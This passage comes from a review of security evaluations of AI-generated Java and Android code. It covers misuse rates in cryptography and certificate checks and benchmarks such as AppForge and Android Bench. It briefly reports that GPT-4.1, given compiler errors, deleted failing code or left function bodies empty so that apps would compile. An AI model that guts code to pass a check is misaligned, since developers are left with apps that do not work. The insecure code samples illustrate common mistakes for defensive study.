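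Tracing a key backwards also turns up harmless constants, such as the name of a text encoding or a position in a list. Rahaman and colleagues added filters to CryptoGuard to discard them. For the eight rules that detect constants and other predictable values, the filters removed 76% of the alerts in 46 open-source Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation and 80% in 6,181 Android apps. The team then read the 1,295 alerts that CryptoGuard still raised on the Apache projects and confirmed 1,277 (98.61%).

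That percentage is the tool's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. It does not measure recall, the share of all misuses that the tool finds. In *Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses*, Zhang, Kabir and colleagues measured both on collections of Java code with known misuses.

| Test set | Known misuses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUBench, from real software | 149 | 100% | 49% |
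| CryptoBench, written for testing | 129 | 86% | 84% |

On MUBench, CryptoGuard raised no false alarms but missed about half of the misuses. It found only 8% of the 39 misuses of `SecretKeySpec`, a class for creating secret keys, and none of the nine misuses of a related class, `SecretKeyFactory`. *CRYLOGGER* (2020), which presents a tool that checks cryptography while a program runs, reports that CryptoGuard's filters caused some of its misses on a version of the second test set.

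Neither set provides much evidence about trust-all code. MUBench has no misuses of certificate or hostname checks, and CryptoBench has four. CryptoGuard found none of the four when Zhang and colleagues ran it. The tool has rules for both patterns, so its version or set-up may explain the misses. Even so, scoring the certificate tasks with CryptoGuard alone would be risky.

Precision can also fall when the tool is run on different code. In *Industrial Experience of Finding Cryptographic Vulnerabilities in Large-scale Codebases* (2020), only 31.88% of CryptoGuard's 69 alerts on eleven projects were correct. All 47 false alarms were among the 48 alerts about random numbers. CryptoGuard's rule simply searches for Java's basic random-number generator, which programs also use for purposes unrelated to security.

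General-purpose analysers are not an easy replacement. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) notes that tools such as CodeQL lack rules for cryptographic misuse. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites a test of Python code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the weakness in question in 18.46% of the samples, while human reviewers found it in 73.84% of the same samples.

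Reviewing the code by hand corrects many of these errors, but it makes comparisons with human developers harder. The figures for human-written apps mostly come from tools that scanned thousands of apps without manual review. If a careful reviewer finds twice as many misuses as a tool does, an assistant scored by a reviewer will look worse than people scored by a tool, even when their code is equally good.

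The units can differ as well. Mousavi and colleagues compare GPT-4's misuse rate for JCA, about 62%, with the 64% that Hazhirpasand and colleagues found in Java projects on GitHub. The first is a share of programs and the second is a share of the places where a project uses JCA (2.5 out of 3.9 on average), so the two numbers may be close by coincidence.

### How the task shapes the answer

The certificate tasks call for the kind of code that Android developers should usually avoid. Google advises using the network security configuration, the XML file described earlier, instead. Android Developers also lists an Android Lint check for any custom trust manager, whether or not its methods are empty.

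A model that follows this advice cannot do well in the Java test. The answer must be a single Java class, so it cannot include an XML file, and the misuse rate excludes programs without a `TrustManager`. The test therefore measures how well a model writes a certificate check when required to, not how often it would write one unprompted, for example when a developer asks it to fetch a customer's balance. The unprompted rate would matter more for most Android apps, and it could be much lower.

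The socket tasks have the opposite design. They ask only for a secure socket to a server, and Java's low-level socket does not verify hostnames, so the model has to add that check without being asked. Omitting the check and adding an empty trust manager each count as one misuse.

The required format may itself cause some misuses. One task asks the model to store an access token in a password-protected file. Lu's instruction also requires a `main` function that can test the program, and the simplest way to supply the password is to hard-code it. A developer might or might not replace it later. Lu and colleagues used the same instruction with every prompt, so their prompts can be compared with one another, but we can't tell from their results how many hard-coded passwords the instruction caused.

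Small changes in wording can accompany large differences in results. GPT-4's misuse rates on the three hostname tasks, which are close paraphrases, were 72%, 39% and 33%. These rates are based on 18, 18 and nine programs, so chance could explain part of the gap. When the researchers swapped single words in their prompts, such as "script" for "program", they saw no significant change in the code. Testing three wordings is better than testing one, but three is still a small number.

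Newer models may also have been trained on the test material, because Mousavi and colleagues published GPT-4's programs and their own findings online. That could help a model avoid the listed misuses or lead it to repeat them, so its score on this benchmark may not show how it handles unfamiliar tasks.

### From a few lines to a whole app

Researchers can ask a model for anything from the next few lines of code to a change in a large project. Larger tasks are closer to real work, but they are harder to score and researchers can run fewer of them.

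| Unit | What the model receives | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The beginning of a file or function | The rest of the app, and whether a developer would accept the suggestion |
| Single function or program | A written task | The manifest, configuration files, other components and most libraries |
| Whole app | A description of the app | Older code that the model would have to fit in with |
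| Change in a real repository | An existing project and a request | Projects that start from nothing, and often Android altogether |

Researchers can collect thousands of completions or single programs and give every model the same tasks. But a model with no flaws found on Lu's tasks could still produce apps with any number of exported components, excess permissions and unsafe libraries.

A test of whole apps can include them, as long as someone checks. The tester has to build the app, start it and reach the screen that opens the connection, and each step can fail for reasons unrelated to security. Researchers have already studied web code at this scale. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites a study of 2,500 PHP websites written by GPT-4, at least 11.16% of which had exploitable vulnerabilities. For Android, AppForge and Android Bench go beyond single programs, though they mainly test whether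 the code works.

Tests in real repositories come closest to the daily work of a coding agent. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, lists SecRepoBench, with 318 tasks in C and C++, and SusVibes, with 186 in Python. Both check whether the same output works and is secure, but neither covers Java or Kotlin. Such tasks often come from vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed in public, and *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) warns that a model's training data may have included such code. The model would then be recalling a fix rather than working one out.

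Besides the size of the task, the tester has to decide how many tries the model gets. In both Java studies, the model answered once and never saw a compiler error. A coding agent can read the errors and try again, so it would probably turn many of GPT-5.5's 61 invalid programs into valid ones. The one-shot test cannot show whether those programs would contain a working certificate check or an empty one.

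## Results for certificate checks, encryption and fingerprint login

In September 2023, GPT-4 misused a security interface in about 68% of the programs that Mousavi and colleagues could score. The rate was 62% for cryptography (JCA), about 85% for secure connections (JSSE), and 100% for both fingerprint login and signing in with Google. When Lu and colleagues repeated the 36 cryptography and connection tasks in 2026, GPT-5.5's misuse rate was 37%, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Most of the improvement was in cryptography. For verifying a server's hostname, the number of secure programs hardly increased.

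The table shows how many valid programs had at least one misuse. All of them are ordinary Java programs.

| Job | GPT-4 (2023) | Llama 3.3 (2026) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure socket | 76 of 76 (100%) | 90 of 90 (100%) | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Hostname verification | 23 of 45 (51%) | 43 of 43 (100%) | 38 of 62 (61%) |
| Certificate validation | 27 of 27 (100%) | 67 of 67 (100%) | 19 of 58 (33%) |
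| Symmetric encryption | 89 of 89 (100%) | 90 of 90 (100%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Symmetric encryption in CBC mode | 78 of 86 (91%) | 42 of 90 (47%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Public-key encryption | 20 of 85 (24%) | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Digital signature | 46 of 83 (55%) | 0 of 81 | 0 of 90 |
| Hashing | 16 of 86 (19%) | 10 of 90 (11%) | 28 of 90 (31%) |
| Message authentication code | 84 of 88 (95%) | 90 of 90 (100%) | 15 of 90 (17%) |
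| Key derived from a password | 59 of 69 (86%) | 65 of 65 (100%) | 73 of 90 (81%) |
| Key storage | 59 of 59 (100%) | 61 of 87 (70%) | 70 of 89 (79%) |
| Random numbers | 3 of 87 (3%) | 11 of 90 (12%) | 0 of 90 |
| All 12 jobs | 580 of 880 (66%) | 569 of 973 (58%) | 373 of 1,019 (37%) |

### Sockets, hostnames and certificates

GPT-4 wrote 76 valid programs that opened a secure socket, and none of them verified the server's hostname. The programs did not switch off a check. They lacked one that Java's low-level socket leaves to the developer, and code with this fault looks complete:

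```java
SSLSocketFactory factory =
    (SSLSocketFactory) SSLSocketFactory.getDefault();
SSLSocket socket =
    (SSLSocket) factory.createSocket("mail.example", 993);
socket.startHandshake();
```

Java still validates the certificate here. Llama 3.3 omitted the same check in all 90 of its socket programs, as did GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model that Lu and colleagues also tested. GPT-5.5 was the only one of the four models that ever included the check, in 20 of its 90 programs. On Android, this matters mainly for the few apps that open their own sockets.

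The hostname tasks explicitly require the check, but about half of GPT-4's valid answers got it wrong. In the example Mousavi and colleagues print, the verifier returns `true` for every name, and GPT-4 added a comment to the effect that the code trusts every server. Researchers have long found the same trust-all code in Android apps.

Llama's 100% rate doesn't show how serious its failures were. Although the task was about hostnames, all 43 valid programs had a faulty certificate check, and 35 of them also had a faulty hostname check. GPT-5.5's 38 failures were all in the hostname check. An attacker could fool the Llama programs with a home-made certificate, but would need a genuine certificate for some domain to fool the 38 from GPT-5.5.

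GPT-5.5's misuse rate for hostnames (61%) is higher than GPT-4's (51%), but it also produced more valid programs. Out of 90 attempts each, GPT-5.5 wrote 24 valid programs with no misuse found and GPT-4 wrote 22, which is no real progress. Some of GPT-5.5's 28 invalid attempts may still have been safe. In another part of the study, Lu and colleagues found GPT-5.5 programs that were invalid because they used `HttpsURLConnection`, which can rely on Java's default checks, instead of the required interface.

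For certificate validation, GPT-4's 100% is based on only the 27 programs that used `TrustManager`. Most of these performed no checks, typically because the methods that should validate the certificate were empty. The published results don't classify the rest by type. Yang and colleagues' catalogue of faults in existing Android apps includes trust managers that check only whether a certificate is present, and others that read only its subject, such as the name of its owner. We don't know how often assistants write these less obvious versions.

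The 2026 figures for certificate validation are easy to misread because they count several faults together. All 67 of Llama's valid programs had a misuse, but only 30 validated certificates improperly. Under the first wording of the task, all 27 valid programs contained a hard-coded password and 20 had a faulty hostname check, but none had a faulty certificate check. Under the second wording, all 28 valid programs had a faulty certificate check.

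GPT-5.5 had a misuse in 19 of its 58 valid programs.

| Wording of the certificate task | Valid programs | With a misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Validate a certificate "to enable secure communication with a server" | 26 | 12 |
| Validate the certificate in a connection | 5 | 0 |
| Implement certificate validation | 27 | 7 |

The 12 programs in the first row contained ten hard-coded passwords and four faulty hostname checks, but no faulty certificate check. Even if all seven programs in the last row had a faulty certificate check, GPT-5.5 would have validated certificates improperly in at most 12% of its valid programs. That is a large improvement on GPT-4 in avoiding the best-documented mistake in Android apps. The hard-coded passwords are a lesser problem because they probably open a file that lists trusted authorities, and the certificates in such a file are public.

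One of the key-storage tasks, saving a server's certificate in a password-protected file, provides rare evidence of what GPT-5.5 does when nobody asks for a certificate or hostname check. Of GPT-5.5's 29 valid programs for this task, eight had a faulty hostname check and three had a faulty certificate check. The task doesn't mention connecting to a server, so these programs presumably tried to download the certificate first. Saving an unfamiliar certificate is unusual, so these results are a poor guide to how GPT-5.5 would write an ordinary request, such as one for a customer's balance.

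### Keys, passwords and encryption modes

GPT-4 failed at symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data, in every valid program it wrote. A typical failure needs only three lines:

```java
SecretKeySpec key =
    new SecretKeySpec("MyFixedKey123456".getBytes(), "AES");
Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding");
cipher.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
```

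The first statement hard-codes the key, and the second sets ECB mode. Of the 89 valid programs, 86 used ECB and 37 had a fixed or predictable key. Java also defaults to ECB when code specifies AES without a mode, so searching the code for "ECB" won't find every case.

When the tasks specified CBC mode, that fault disappeared but others appeared. CBC needs a fresh, unpredictable starting value for each message, but GPT-4 used a predictable one in 71 of 86 valid programs, and a fixed or predictable key in 77.

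Fixed keys also caused most failures with message authentication codes. Such a code is a short value computed from a message and a secret key, and the recipient uses it to check that nobody has changed the message. Anyone who knows the key can change the message and compute a new code. In 84 of its 88 valid programs, GPT-4 used a key that was hard-coded or not random enough.

GPT-4 also signed data with RSA keys of 512 or 1,024 bits, which were once acceptable but are shorter than the recommended minimum of 2,048. When it derived a key from a password, it used a predictable salt in 57 of 69 valid programs. A salt is a random value combined with the password so that an attacker can't prepare guesses in advance. GPT-4 did much better with random numbers and fairly well with hashing.

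A developer who takes the first answer gets only one of these 30 attempts, so Mousavi and colleagues also reported GPT-4's first answer to each of their 48 tasks. Only eight of these answers compiled, used the right interface and had no misuse.

By 2026 several of these faults had disappeared from GPT-5.5's code. Lu and colleagues found no short keys, predictable salts, predictable random-number seeds or outdated authentication codes. They also found no key derivation with fewer than 1,000 rounds, the old minimum. A model can avoid each of these faults by replacing one value or call with a better one.

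Passwords and keys are harder to handle securely because the program has to get the secret from somewhere. GPT-5.5 hard-coded a password in all 60 programs that stored a cryptographic key or an access token. Of the 90 programs that derived a key from a password, 73 contained a misuse. Under the first two wordings of that task, every misuse was a hard-coded password.

These rates may overstate the problem for Android, partly because the required `main` function encourages a sample password. An Android app can also keep its keys in the system's own KeyStore without supplying a password. The results for hard-coded encryption keys apply more directly, because Android apps create keys with the same Java classes.

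Llama used ECB in all 90 of its symmetric encryption programs, but never with a fixed key. It did use a fixed key in all 90 of its programs for message authentication codes. It made no mistakes with public-key encryption or digital signatures, where GPT-4 had often chosen keys that were too short.

### One wording can decide the rate

GPT-5.5 nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed at symmetric encryption, depending on how the task was worded. The one-in-three failure rate in the table is an average across these wordings.

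| Job | Wording that went wrong | Programs with a misuse | Other two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric encryption | Two functions that encrypt and decrypt a string | 30 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| The same in CBC mode | Two functions that encrypt and decrypt a string | 28 of 30 | 2 of 60 |
| Hashing | Implement a message digest | 28 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Message authentication code | Calculate a code to verify a message | 15 of 30 | 0 of 60 |

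With the first of these wordings, all 30 programs had a fixed key and 28 of them also used ECB. When asked to implement an encryption or decryption algorithm, GPT-5.5 made neither mistake. The hashing task went wrong because GPT-5.5 chose a broken hash function, the category that includes MD5 and SHA-1. It always chose a sound one for the other two hashing tasks, both of which mentioned checking whether data had changed.

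These four wordings produced 101 of the 103 GPT-5.5 programs with a misuse, not counting programs for connections, key derivation and key storage. If the researchers had worded the hashing task differently, GPT-5.5's misuse rate on it might have been close to zero, and the model would not appear worse at hashing than GPT-4. The rate for a single job is therefore weak evidence about that job in general, even when based on 90 programs.

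A secure answer to one request therefore gives developers little assurance that the next will be secure. GPT-5.5 can evidently write encryption code without a fixed key or ECB, but it used both when asked for two simple functions. GPT-4 failed at symmetric encryption under all three wordings.

### Fingerprint login and signing in with Google

Only the fingerprint tasks in the two studies produced Android code that was scored. GPT-4 struggled to write this code at all, and its 100% misuse rate is based on only nine programs. In all nine, the fault was that the fingerprint did not unlock a cryptographic key.

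An Android app can ask for a fingerprint in two ways:

```java
prompt.authenticate(promptInfo);
prompt.authenticate(promptInfo, cryptoObject);
```

The first call returns whether the fingerprint matched, and the app's code determines what happens next. With the second, a match also unlocks a key that the app can use to decrypt the user's login details or other data. An attacker with full control of the device may be able to make the app behave as if the fingerprint had matched. If the data is encrypted with a key that only a real match unlocks, the attacker can't read it just by getting past the login screen. Mousavi and colleagues say Google recommends the second call for this reason.

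Apps written by people use both the plain and the key-based method. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026), a study of how much personal data Android apps collect, found the plain method in the banking app Canara ePassbook and the key-based one in the payment app PalmPay. It also found that 27 apps (48.21%) still used a deprecated fingerprint interface. By that study's standard, the plain method is acceptable because Android never gives the app the fingerprint itself. The seriousness of GPT-4's omission depends on what the login protects. A payment app has good reason to require the key, but an app that only hides recipes could do without it.

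We have no comparable figure for GPT-5.5 or any later model.

GPT-4 also misused Google OAuth, the interface for signing in with a Google account or requesting access to its data, in all 47 programs that the researchers scored. Every one of the 47 had these four faults:

- It kept the secret that identifies the application to Google in the code or in a local file.
- It omitted the `state` value, a random number that ties Google's reply to the session that requested it.
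- It did not use PKCE, a safeguard that confirms that the application finishing the sign-in is the one that started it.
- It did not authenticate the service provider.

GPT-4 chose the authorization code flow, which is generally considered the safest of OAuth's sign-in flows. The 100% misuse rate is partly due to strict scoring, which counted a program as misuse if it missed any requirement on the researchers' list. The tasks covered web applications and ordinary Java programs, but PKCE is at least as important for Android, because anyone who installs an app can get at a secret shipped inside it.

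### How far the results can be compared

GPT-5.5 and Llama can be compared directly because they received the same prompts and the same reviewer scored their programs with the same rules. GPT-5.5's misuse rate was 22 percentage points lower overall. It did better in most jobs, but Llama did better at hashing and key storage.

The comparison with GPT-4 is less exact. Both studies used the same tasks and types of misuse, but Lu and colleagues added instructions about the form of the program, and different people judged the code. Lu's team also repaired missing imports, which Mousavi and colleagues say often stopped GPT-4's programs from compiling. These repairs would make GPT-5.5 look better at producing valid programs. The differences between the studies are probably too small to explain the fall in the overall misuse rate from 66% to 37%, but they could explain the ten-point rise for hostname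 verification.

GPT-4's 68% rate across all its tasks also shouldn't be compared with GPT-5.5's 37%, because the 68% includes fingerprint login and Google OAuth, which GPT-5.5 never attempted.

Comparisons with human developers are even weaker. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* cites a 2013 study by Egele and colleagues in which 88% of 11,748 Android apps misused at least one cryptographic interface. That rate is well above GPT-5.5's, but a whole app has far more places for such a mistake than one short program.

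Lu and colleagues tested the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 in a single turn with reasoning turned off, so these figures don't show the best it could do. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the figures also don't describe the best model available at the end of 2026.

The most similar later test, *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026), used much smaller models. It adapted ten of Mousavi's misuse types to Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, and collected 6,000 programs from each of five open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model was small enough to run on a single powerful graphics card. The study aimed to make the models' code safer, but first measured how the models performed without help.

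| Model | Avoided the misuse in question | Avoided it in a structurally valid program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 62% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 45% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46% | 21% |

The researchers checked each program for only one type of misuse, so a program that avoided a fixed key could still have had another fault. Both columns are shares of all attempts. The second column is closer to the joint yield in the earlier study, but the tasks and languages are different, so the models can't be ranked against GPT-5.5. The researchers also left out sockets, hostnames and certificates, the area where GPT-5.5 did worst relative to its other results. The results do show that basic cryptographic mistakes were still common in late 2026 among small models that developers can run on their own machines.

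### Suggestions in an Android editor

None of these experiments shows what happens when a developer accepts code completions while writing an Android app. Guardsquare's *Why Your IntelliJ AI Assistant Needs a Security Sidekick* (2024) gives four examples from JetBrains' assistant. Guardsquare, which sells mobile security tools, wrote the article to promote its scanner. It chose the examples and does not report how many suggestions it examined, so the article shows that such completions occurred but not how often.

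- The assistant completed a custom hostname verifier in a way that would let a malicious server impersonate the app's own.
- It included TLS 1.1 among the protocol versions that a socket would accept. An attacker might then be able to force the connection down to that older, weaker version.
- It suggested loading material from another app with a setting that ignores Android's security restrictions. If a malicious app on the device used the expected package name, the developer's app would load the attacker's material.
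- It encrypted data with AES in CBC mode, which Guardsquare considers vulnerable to attacks that exploit the way the last block is padded. It recommends GCM.

The first example repeats the trust-all code from the Java tests in an Android project, although here the developer had already begun to write a custom verifier. The third could not have come up in the Java tests because it depends on how Android apps share code and resources. The fourth would have counted as secure in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, which uses CBC as the secure alternative to ECB. The same line of code can therefore count as secure in one evaluation and insecure in another, so a misuse rate means little without the list of rules used to calculate it.

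Guardsquare also asked the assistant's chat about the suggested code. The chat correctly identified the security problems and described cases where such code might be legitimate, such as connecting to a test server. It also commented on security whenever it supplied its own code, while the completions appeared without any warning. Guardsquare points out that developers are unlikely to ask the chat about every line they accept.

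Researchers have also relied on models to recognize faults in code. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) tested seven older assistants on 81 Python tasks and found vulnerabilities in code from all of them. The static analyser CodeQL could not detect six of the twelve weaknesses they were looking for, so they used GPT-4o to search for those six. GPT-4o was also one of the seven assistants tested, so it reviewed its own code along with the rest.

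## Results for whole apps and other Android weaknesses

A coding assistant that writes a whole Android app chooses which components other apps can start, which permissions to request, where to keep the user's data and which libraries to include. These decisions never come up in a short Java program. Two benchmarks test whether models can build or change Android apps, but neither scores the security of the result. A large audit of AI-built applications looked for vulnerabilities, but it covered only web applications. We therefore don't know how often assistants produce most Android weaknesses.

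### Apps built from a description

*APPFORGE* (Ran, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had models write 101 Android apps from scratch, based on real apps from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android software. An automated agent operated each real app and recorded its taps and what appeared on the screen. A language model turned the recordings into a description and tests for each app, and five Android developers from the team behind the messaging app WeChat checked them.

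The model receives the description and an almost empty app template. It returns the files it wants to add or replace, which can include the manifest. An automated system then scores the app in three steps.

1. It compiles the files into an app that a phone can install.
2. It runs the app on an emulated Android 12 phone and performs the tests. A typical test taps a named button and checks whether the right element appears.
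3. It sends the app unexpected inputs to see whether it crashes.

An app counts as a success if it compiles and passes all its tests, even if it crashes in the third step. The table shows the results after the first attempt and after the model saw its compiler errors and tried again.

| Model | Compiled at first | Succeeded at first | Compiled after feedback | Succeeded after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
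| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 46% | 15% | 82% | 19% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 80% | 12% | 90% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 8% | 68% | 14% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 41% | 1% | 77% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 1% | 74% | 1% |

Compiler feedback got many more apps to compile but few more to work. Running Claude 4 Opus in a simple coding agent left its success rate at 12%. All these models are more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can build.

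An app that compiles may still not work. When given its errors, GPT-4.1 often deleted the code that caused them, and its average app shrank from 367 lines to 58. Most of the apps that then compiled failed to start. In one case, GPT-4.1 replaced a faulty function with an empty body. An empty trust manager would also compile, but Ran and colleagues don't report whether any of the generated apps contained one.

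Their paper describes the goal as an app that also runs securely, but none of its four measures (compilation, tests passed, crashes and overall success) covers security. Many of the tasks could have been checked for security problems, since about 63% involve work with the Android system, such as permissions, hardware access or communication with other apps, and 32% involve work such as storing data or calling an online service. An app could pass every test while requesting permissions it never uses or saving private data where other apps can read it.

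One result does concern a security setting. Many of the first attempts failed to compile because of manifest entries like this one:

```xml
<activity android:name=".MainActivity">
    <intent-filter>
        <action android:name="android.intent.action.MAIN" />
        <category android:name="android.intent.category.LAUNCHER" />
    </intent-filter>
</activity>
```

An intent filter lists the messages that a component accepts. Since Android 12, a component with such a filter must also have an `android:exported` setting, which determines whether other apps can start it. This setting was missing from about 73 of GPT-4.1's 101 first attempts, about 12 of GPT-5's and about 10 of those by Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. With compiler feedback, each model's count fell to between three and five.

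These are build errors, not vulnerabilities, because an app that doesn't compile can't expose anything. The build process also doesn't check whether the developer chose the right value. `true` is correct for the screen above, because the phone's home screen has to start it, but unsafe for a service that only the developer's own app needs. The app would compile in either case. The study doesn't report which values the models chose when they corrected the error, so we can't tell how often they exposed a component by mistake.

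### From small fixes to several days' work

Google took most of the tasks for its benchmark, Android Bench, from existing projects. According to Google's *Elevating AI-assisted Android development and improving LLMs with Android Bench*, the models it tested for the March 2026 launch completed between 16% and 72% of the tasks.

Google selected the 100 tasks from 38,989 pull requests (proposed code changes) in popular Android repositories on GitHub. The model reads a description of a problem and edits the project, and then tests check whether the change works. The median task requires changing 32 lines, and the largest requires changing 435. The tasks cover areas such as screen layout, data storage, the camera and the permissions an app requests while running.

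The top score on Google's *Android Bench* rose from 84.5% in July, for Claude Fable 5 (Lopez-Latorre, 2026, *Evolving how LLMs are measured for Android*), to 91.8% by 11 August. Better models may not explain the whole rise, because in July Google also updated the software through which the models work on the tasks. GPT-5.5's score rose from 74.0% in June to 80.2% in July, according to Google's *Leaderboard Archive* (2026).

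GPT-5.5 scored 80% on Android Bench but had a 37% misuse rate in the Java tests. Developers can't tell from the Android Bench score how the model handles keys or certificates.

With the best models scoring close to the maximum, Google replaced the benchmark in September. *Android Bench 2.0* (2026) introduced tasks that would take an engineer several days to a week. Of the 30 tasks, 15 involve building a new app or adding a feature to an existing one. Another 13 move an existing app to a different library or design, and two convert apps written with cross-platform tools into native Android apps. The largest changes run to thousands of lines and almost 300 files. Several tasks build parts of a food-delivery app that Google has never published, so that models can't recall a solution from their training data.

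Android Developers describes two scores. The completion rate measures how much of a task the agent finished:

> completion rate = (w₁ × function + w₂ × regression + w₃ × requirements + w₄ × appearance) × penalties

Each of the four components is a score from 0 to 1:

- Function is whether the new code does its job, including whether it saves data correctly.
- Regression is whether the project's existing tests still pass.
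- Requirements is whether the agent followed the instructions, such as which library version to use.
- Appearance is whether the screens match the design.

The weights (w₁ to w₄) add up to 1 and vary by task. In one conversion task, appearance counted for two thirds of the score, function for a fifth and requirements for the rest. An agent that got 0.83 for appearance and full marks for the other two scored 0.89 overall.

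A build failure, cheating or reusing files from the old cross-platform app reduces the completion rate to zero, and using outdated Android interfaces halves it. There is no penalty for insecure code. The second score, the pass rate, is the share of runs with a perfect completion rate of 1.

These are the top results in Google's archive for 11 November 2026. Each model ran in its own company's coding agent and attempted every task five times.

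| Model | Pass rate | Likely range | Average completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40.0% | 24–56% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.3% | 22–52% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.3% | 15–43% | 82.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28.7% | 14–43% | 81.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.0% | 13–42% | 82.2% |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of these five models is uncertain. Google has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the Gemini models, and it uses one of them to judge how the screens look. The best Gemini model nevertheless came seventh, with 23.3%.

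Agents usually completed most of a task but missed something hard to see. In one case, a video kept playing in the background after the user scrolled past it. In another, rotating the phone erased what the user had typed. Android Developers notes that the apps looked finished and that a senior engineer would catch the remaining faults in a code review. Google found these faults because it tested for them, but it describes no similar tests for exposed components or unsafe certificate checks.

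### Sensitive apps without a security score

Some Android Bench 2.0 tasks involve apps in which a security mistake could seriously harm users, including the password manager Bitwarden, the messaging app Signal and the Bitcoin wallet BlueWallet. One task is to replace the networking library of the podcast player Pocket Casts, which changes the code that connects to its servers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra passed that task in all five runs.

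Those passes show that the app could still exchange data with a local stand-in server that Google set up for the test. Google doesn't say that it presented the app with a false certificate, as Yang and colleagues did when they tested apps from Google Play, so we can't tell from a pass whether the new networking code would reject an impostor server.

In another task, models had to add login by text message to the food-delivery app. All five models in the table failed it in every run, with average completion rates between 64% and 71%. Google reports only that the runs "failed validation", so the logins were not necessarily insecure. The problem might have been a missing screen or a mismatch with the design.

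Android Bench may catch a few security faults indirectly. For example, if a project's existing tests cover its encryption, an agent that breaks the encryption will lose points for regression. If a task tells the agent to follow a security rule, doing so could also count towards the requirements score. The results wouldn't list these security faults separately, and outsiders can't examine the tasks because the data is private.

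### AI-built applications on the web

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) looked for vulnerabilities in finished applications that were already online. "Vibe coding" means describing an application in ordinary language and leaving nearly all the programming to an AI agent. The researchers searched GitHub for traces of two such tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and narrowed the results in several steps.

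| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Repositories with traces of either tool | 74,800 |
| Left after filtering by size, documentation and purpose | 38,078 |
| Started by AI, with at least 90% of commits and code lines written by AI | 9,041 |
| Web applications among these | 8,695 |
| Web applications that were online | 984 |
| Chosen at random and audited | 200 |
| Found to have at least one vulnerability | 182 |

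The study's best-known figure, 91%, is the share of the 200 audited applications that were vulnerable. The share among all 9,041 applications is unknown because the researchers did not audit the other 8,841. The random sample represents the 984 web applications that were online fairly well, but it represents applications that were not online, were built with other tools or were kept private less well.

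None of the 200 was a native Android app. The researchers don't report how many of the 9,041 were, but the number must be small. Web applications made up 96.17% of the collection and games, the next largest category, 1.08%, so any separate category for mobile apps could have contained at most about 98.

Two AI agents audited each application with two different sets of security instructions, producing 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent traced whether an attacker's input could reach the faulty code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which narrowed the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then reviewed each one separately and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. These findings are much closer to real vulnerabilities than the misuses counted in the Java tests.

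The team also checked whether the audit had missed much. Two outside experts examined 20 of the applications without seeing the results and found nothing new. The method also found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in a practice application. Using Claude Code as one of the auditors could have biased the results, since it had also written many of the applications. The researchers used a second agent and human reviewers to reduce this risk.

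About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. The four most common categories were these:

| Category | Typical fault | Vulnerabilities | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | The server doesn't check whether a user may see or change the data | 339 | 64.0% |
| Injection | The application runs or displays outside input without making it safe | 199 | 54.0% |
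| Authentication failures | The login or session check is missing or doesn't work | 176 | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | The application protects secrets or data badly | 112 | 36.5% |

The study has no matching group of human-written applications, so it can't show that AI-built ones are less secure. The researchers list OWASP's industry rates, which are far lower, beside their own, but warn against comparing them directly because the methods and applications are so different.

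Larger applications also had more vulnerabilities. Those with up to 5,000 lines of code had about two on average, while those with more than 20,000 had about 12. An audit of the AppForge apps would have to account for size, because GPT-5's apps averaged only about 350 lines and might have few flaws simply because they are short.

The most useful finding for Android developers is probably that more than half of the vulnerabilities (625 of 1,186) were in server code. Many Android apps store users' accounts and data on a server. If an AI agent writes a server that doesn't check who is requesting data, attackers can request it directly without going through the app.

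Some of the faults in browser code resemble Android mistakes. One application stored login tokens in the browser after encoding them in Base64, which anyone can reverse. An Android app could store tokens just as carelessly, but Android's private storage protects files differently, so we can't infer from the web results how often an assistant would make this mistake on Android. Web apps also have no exported components or manifest permissions, so the results don't cover weaknesses in those.

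Deng and colleagues also tested whether a more recent model would repeat the mistakes. They restored 70 projects to the point just before a vulnerability appeared, then asked GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, for the same feature in a short prompt that didn't reveal the security requirement. It introduced the same or a similar vulnerability in 54 of 210 runs (25.7%). The researchers had chosen only tasks that had gone wrong before, so this figure is not the model's failure rate in everyday work. When they repeated the experiment with other models, prompts and agent settings, three identical runs gave a mixture of secure and insecure results 22% of the time. Auditing one generated app is therefore a poor guide to what the same assistant will write next time, on the web or presumably on Android.

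Security tests of generated code in other languages are even less applicable to Android. Morkonda and colleagues, for example, compared seven assistants using only Python programs, which have no Android manifest.

### Where there is Android evidence

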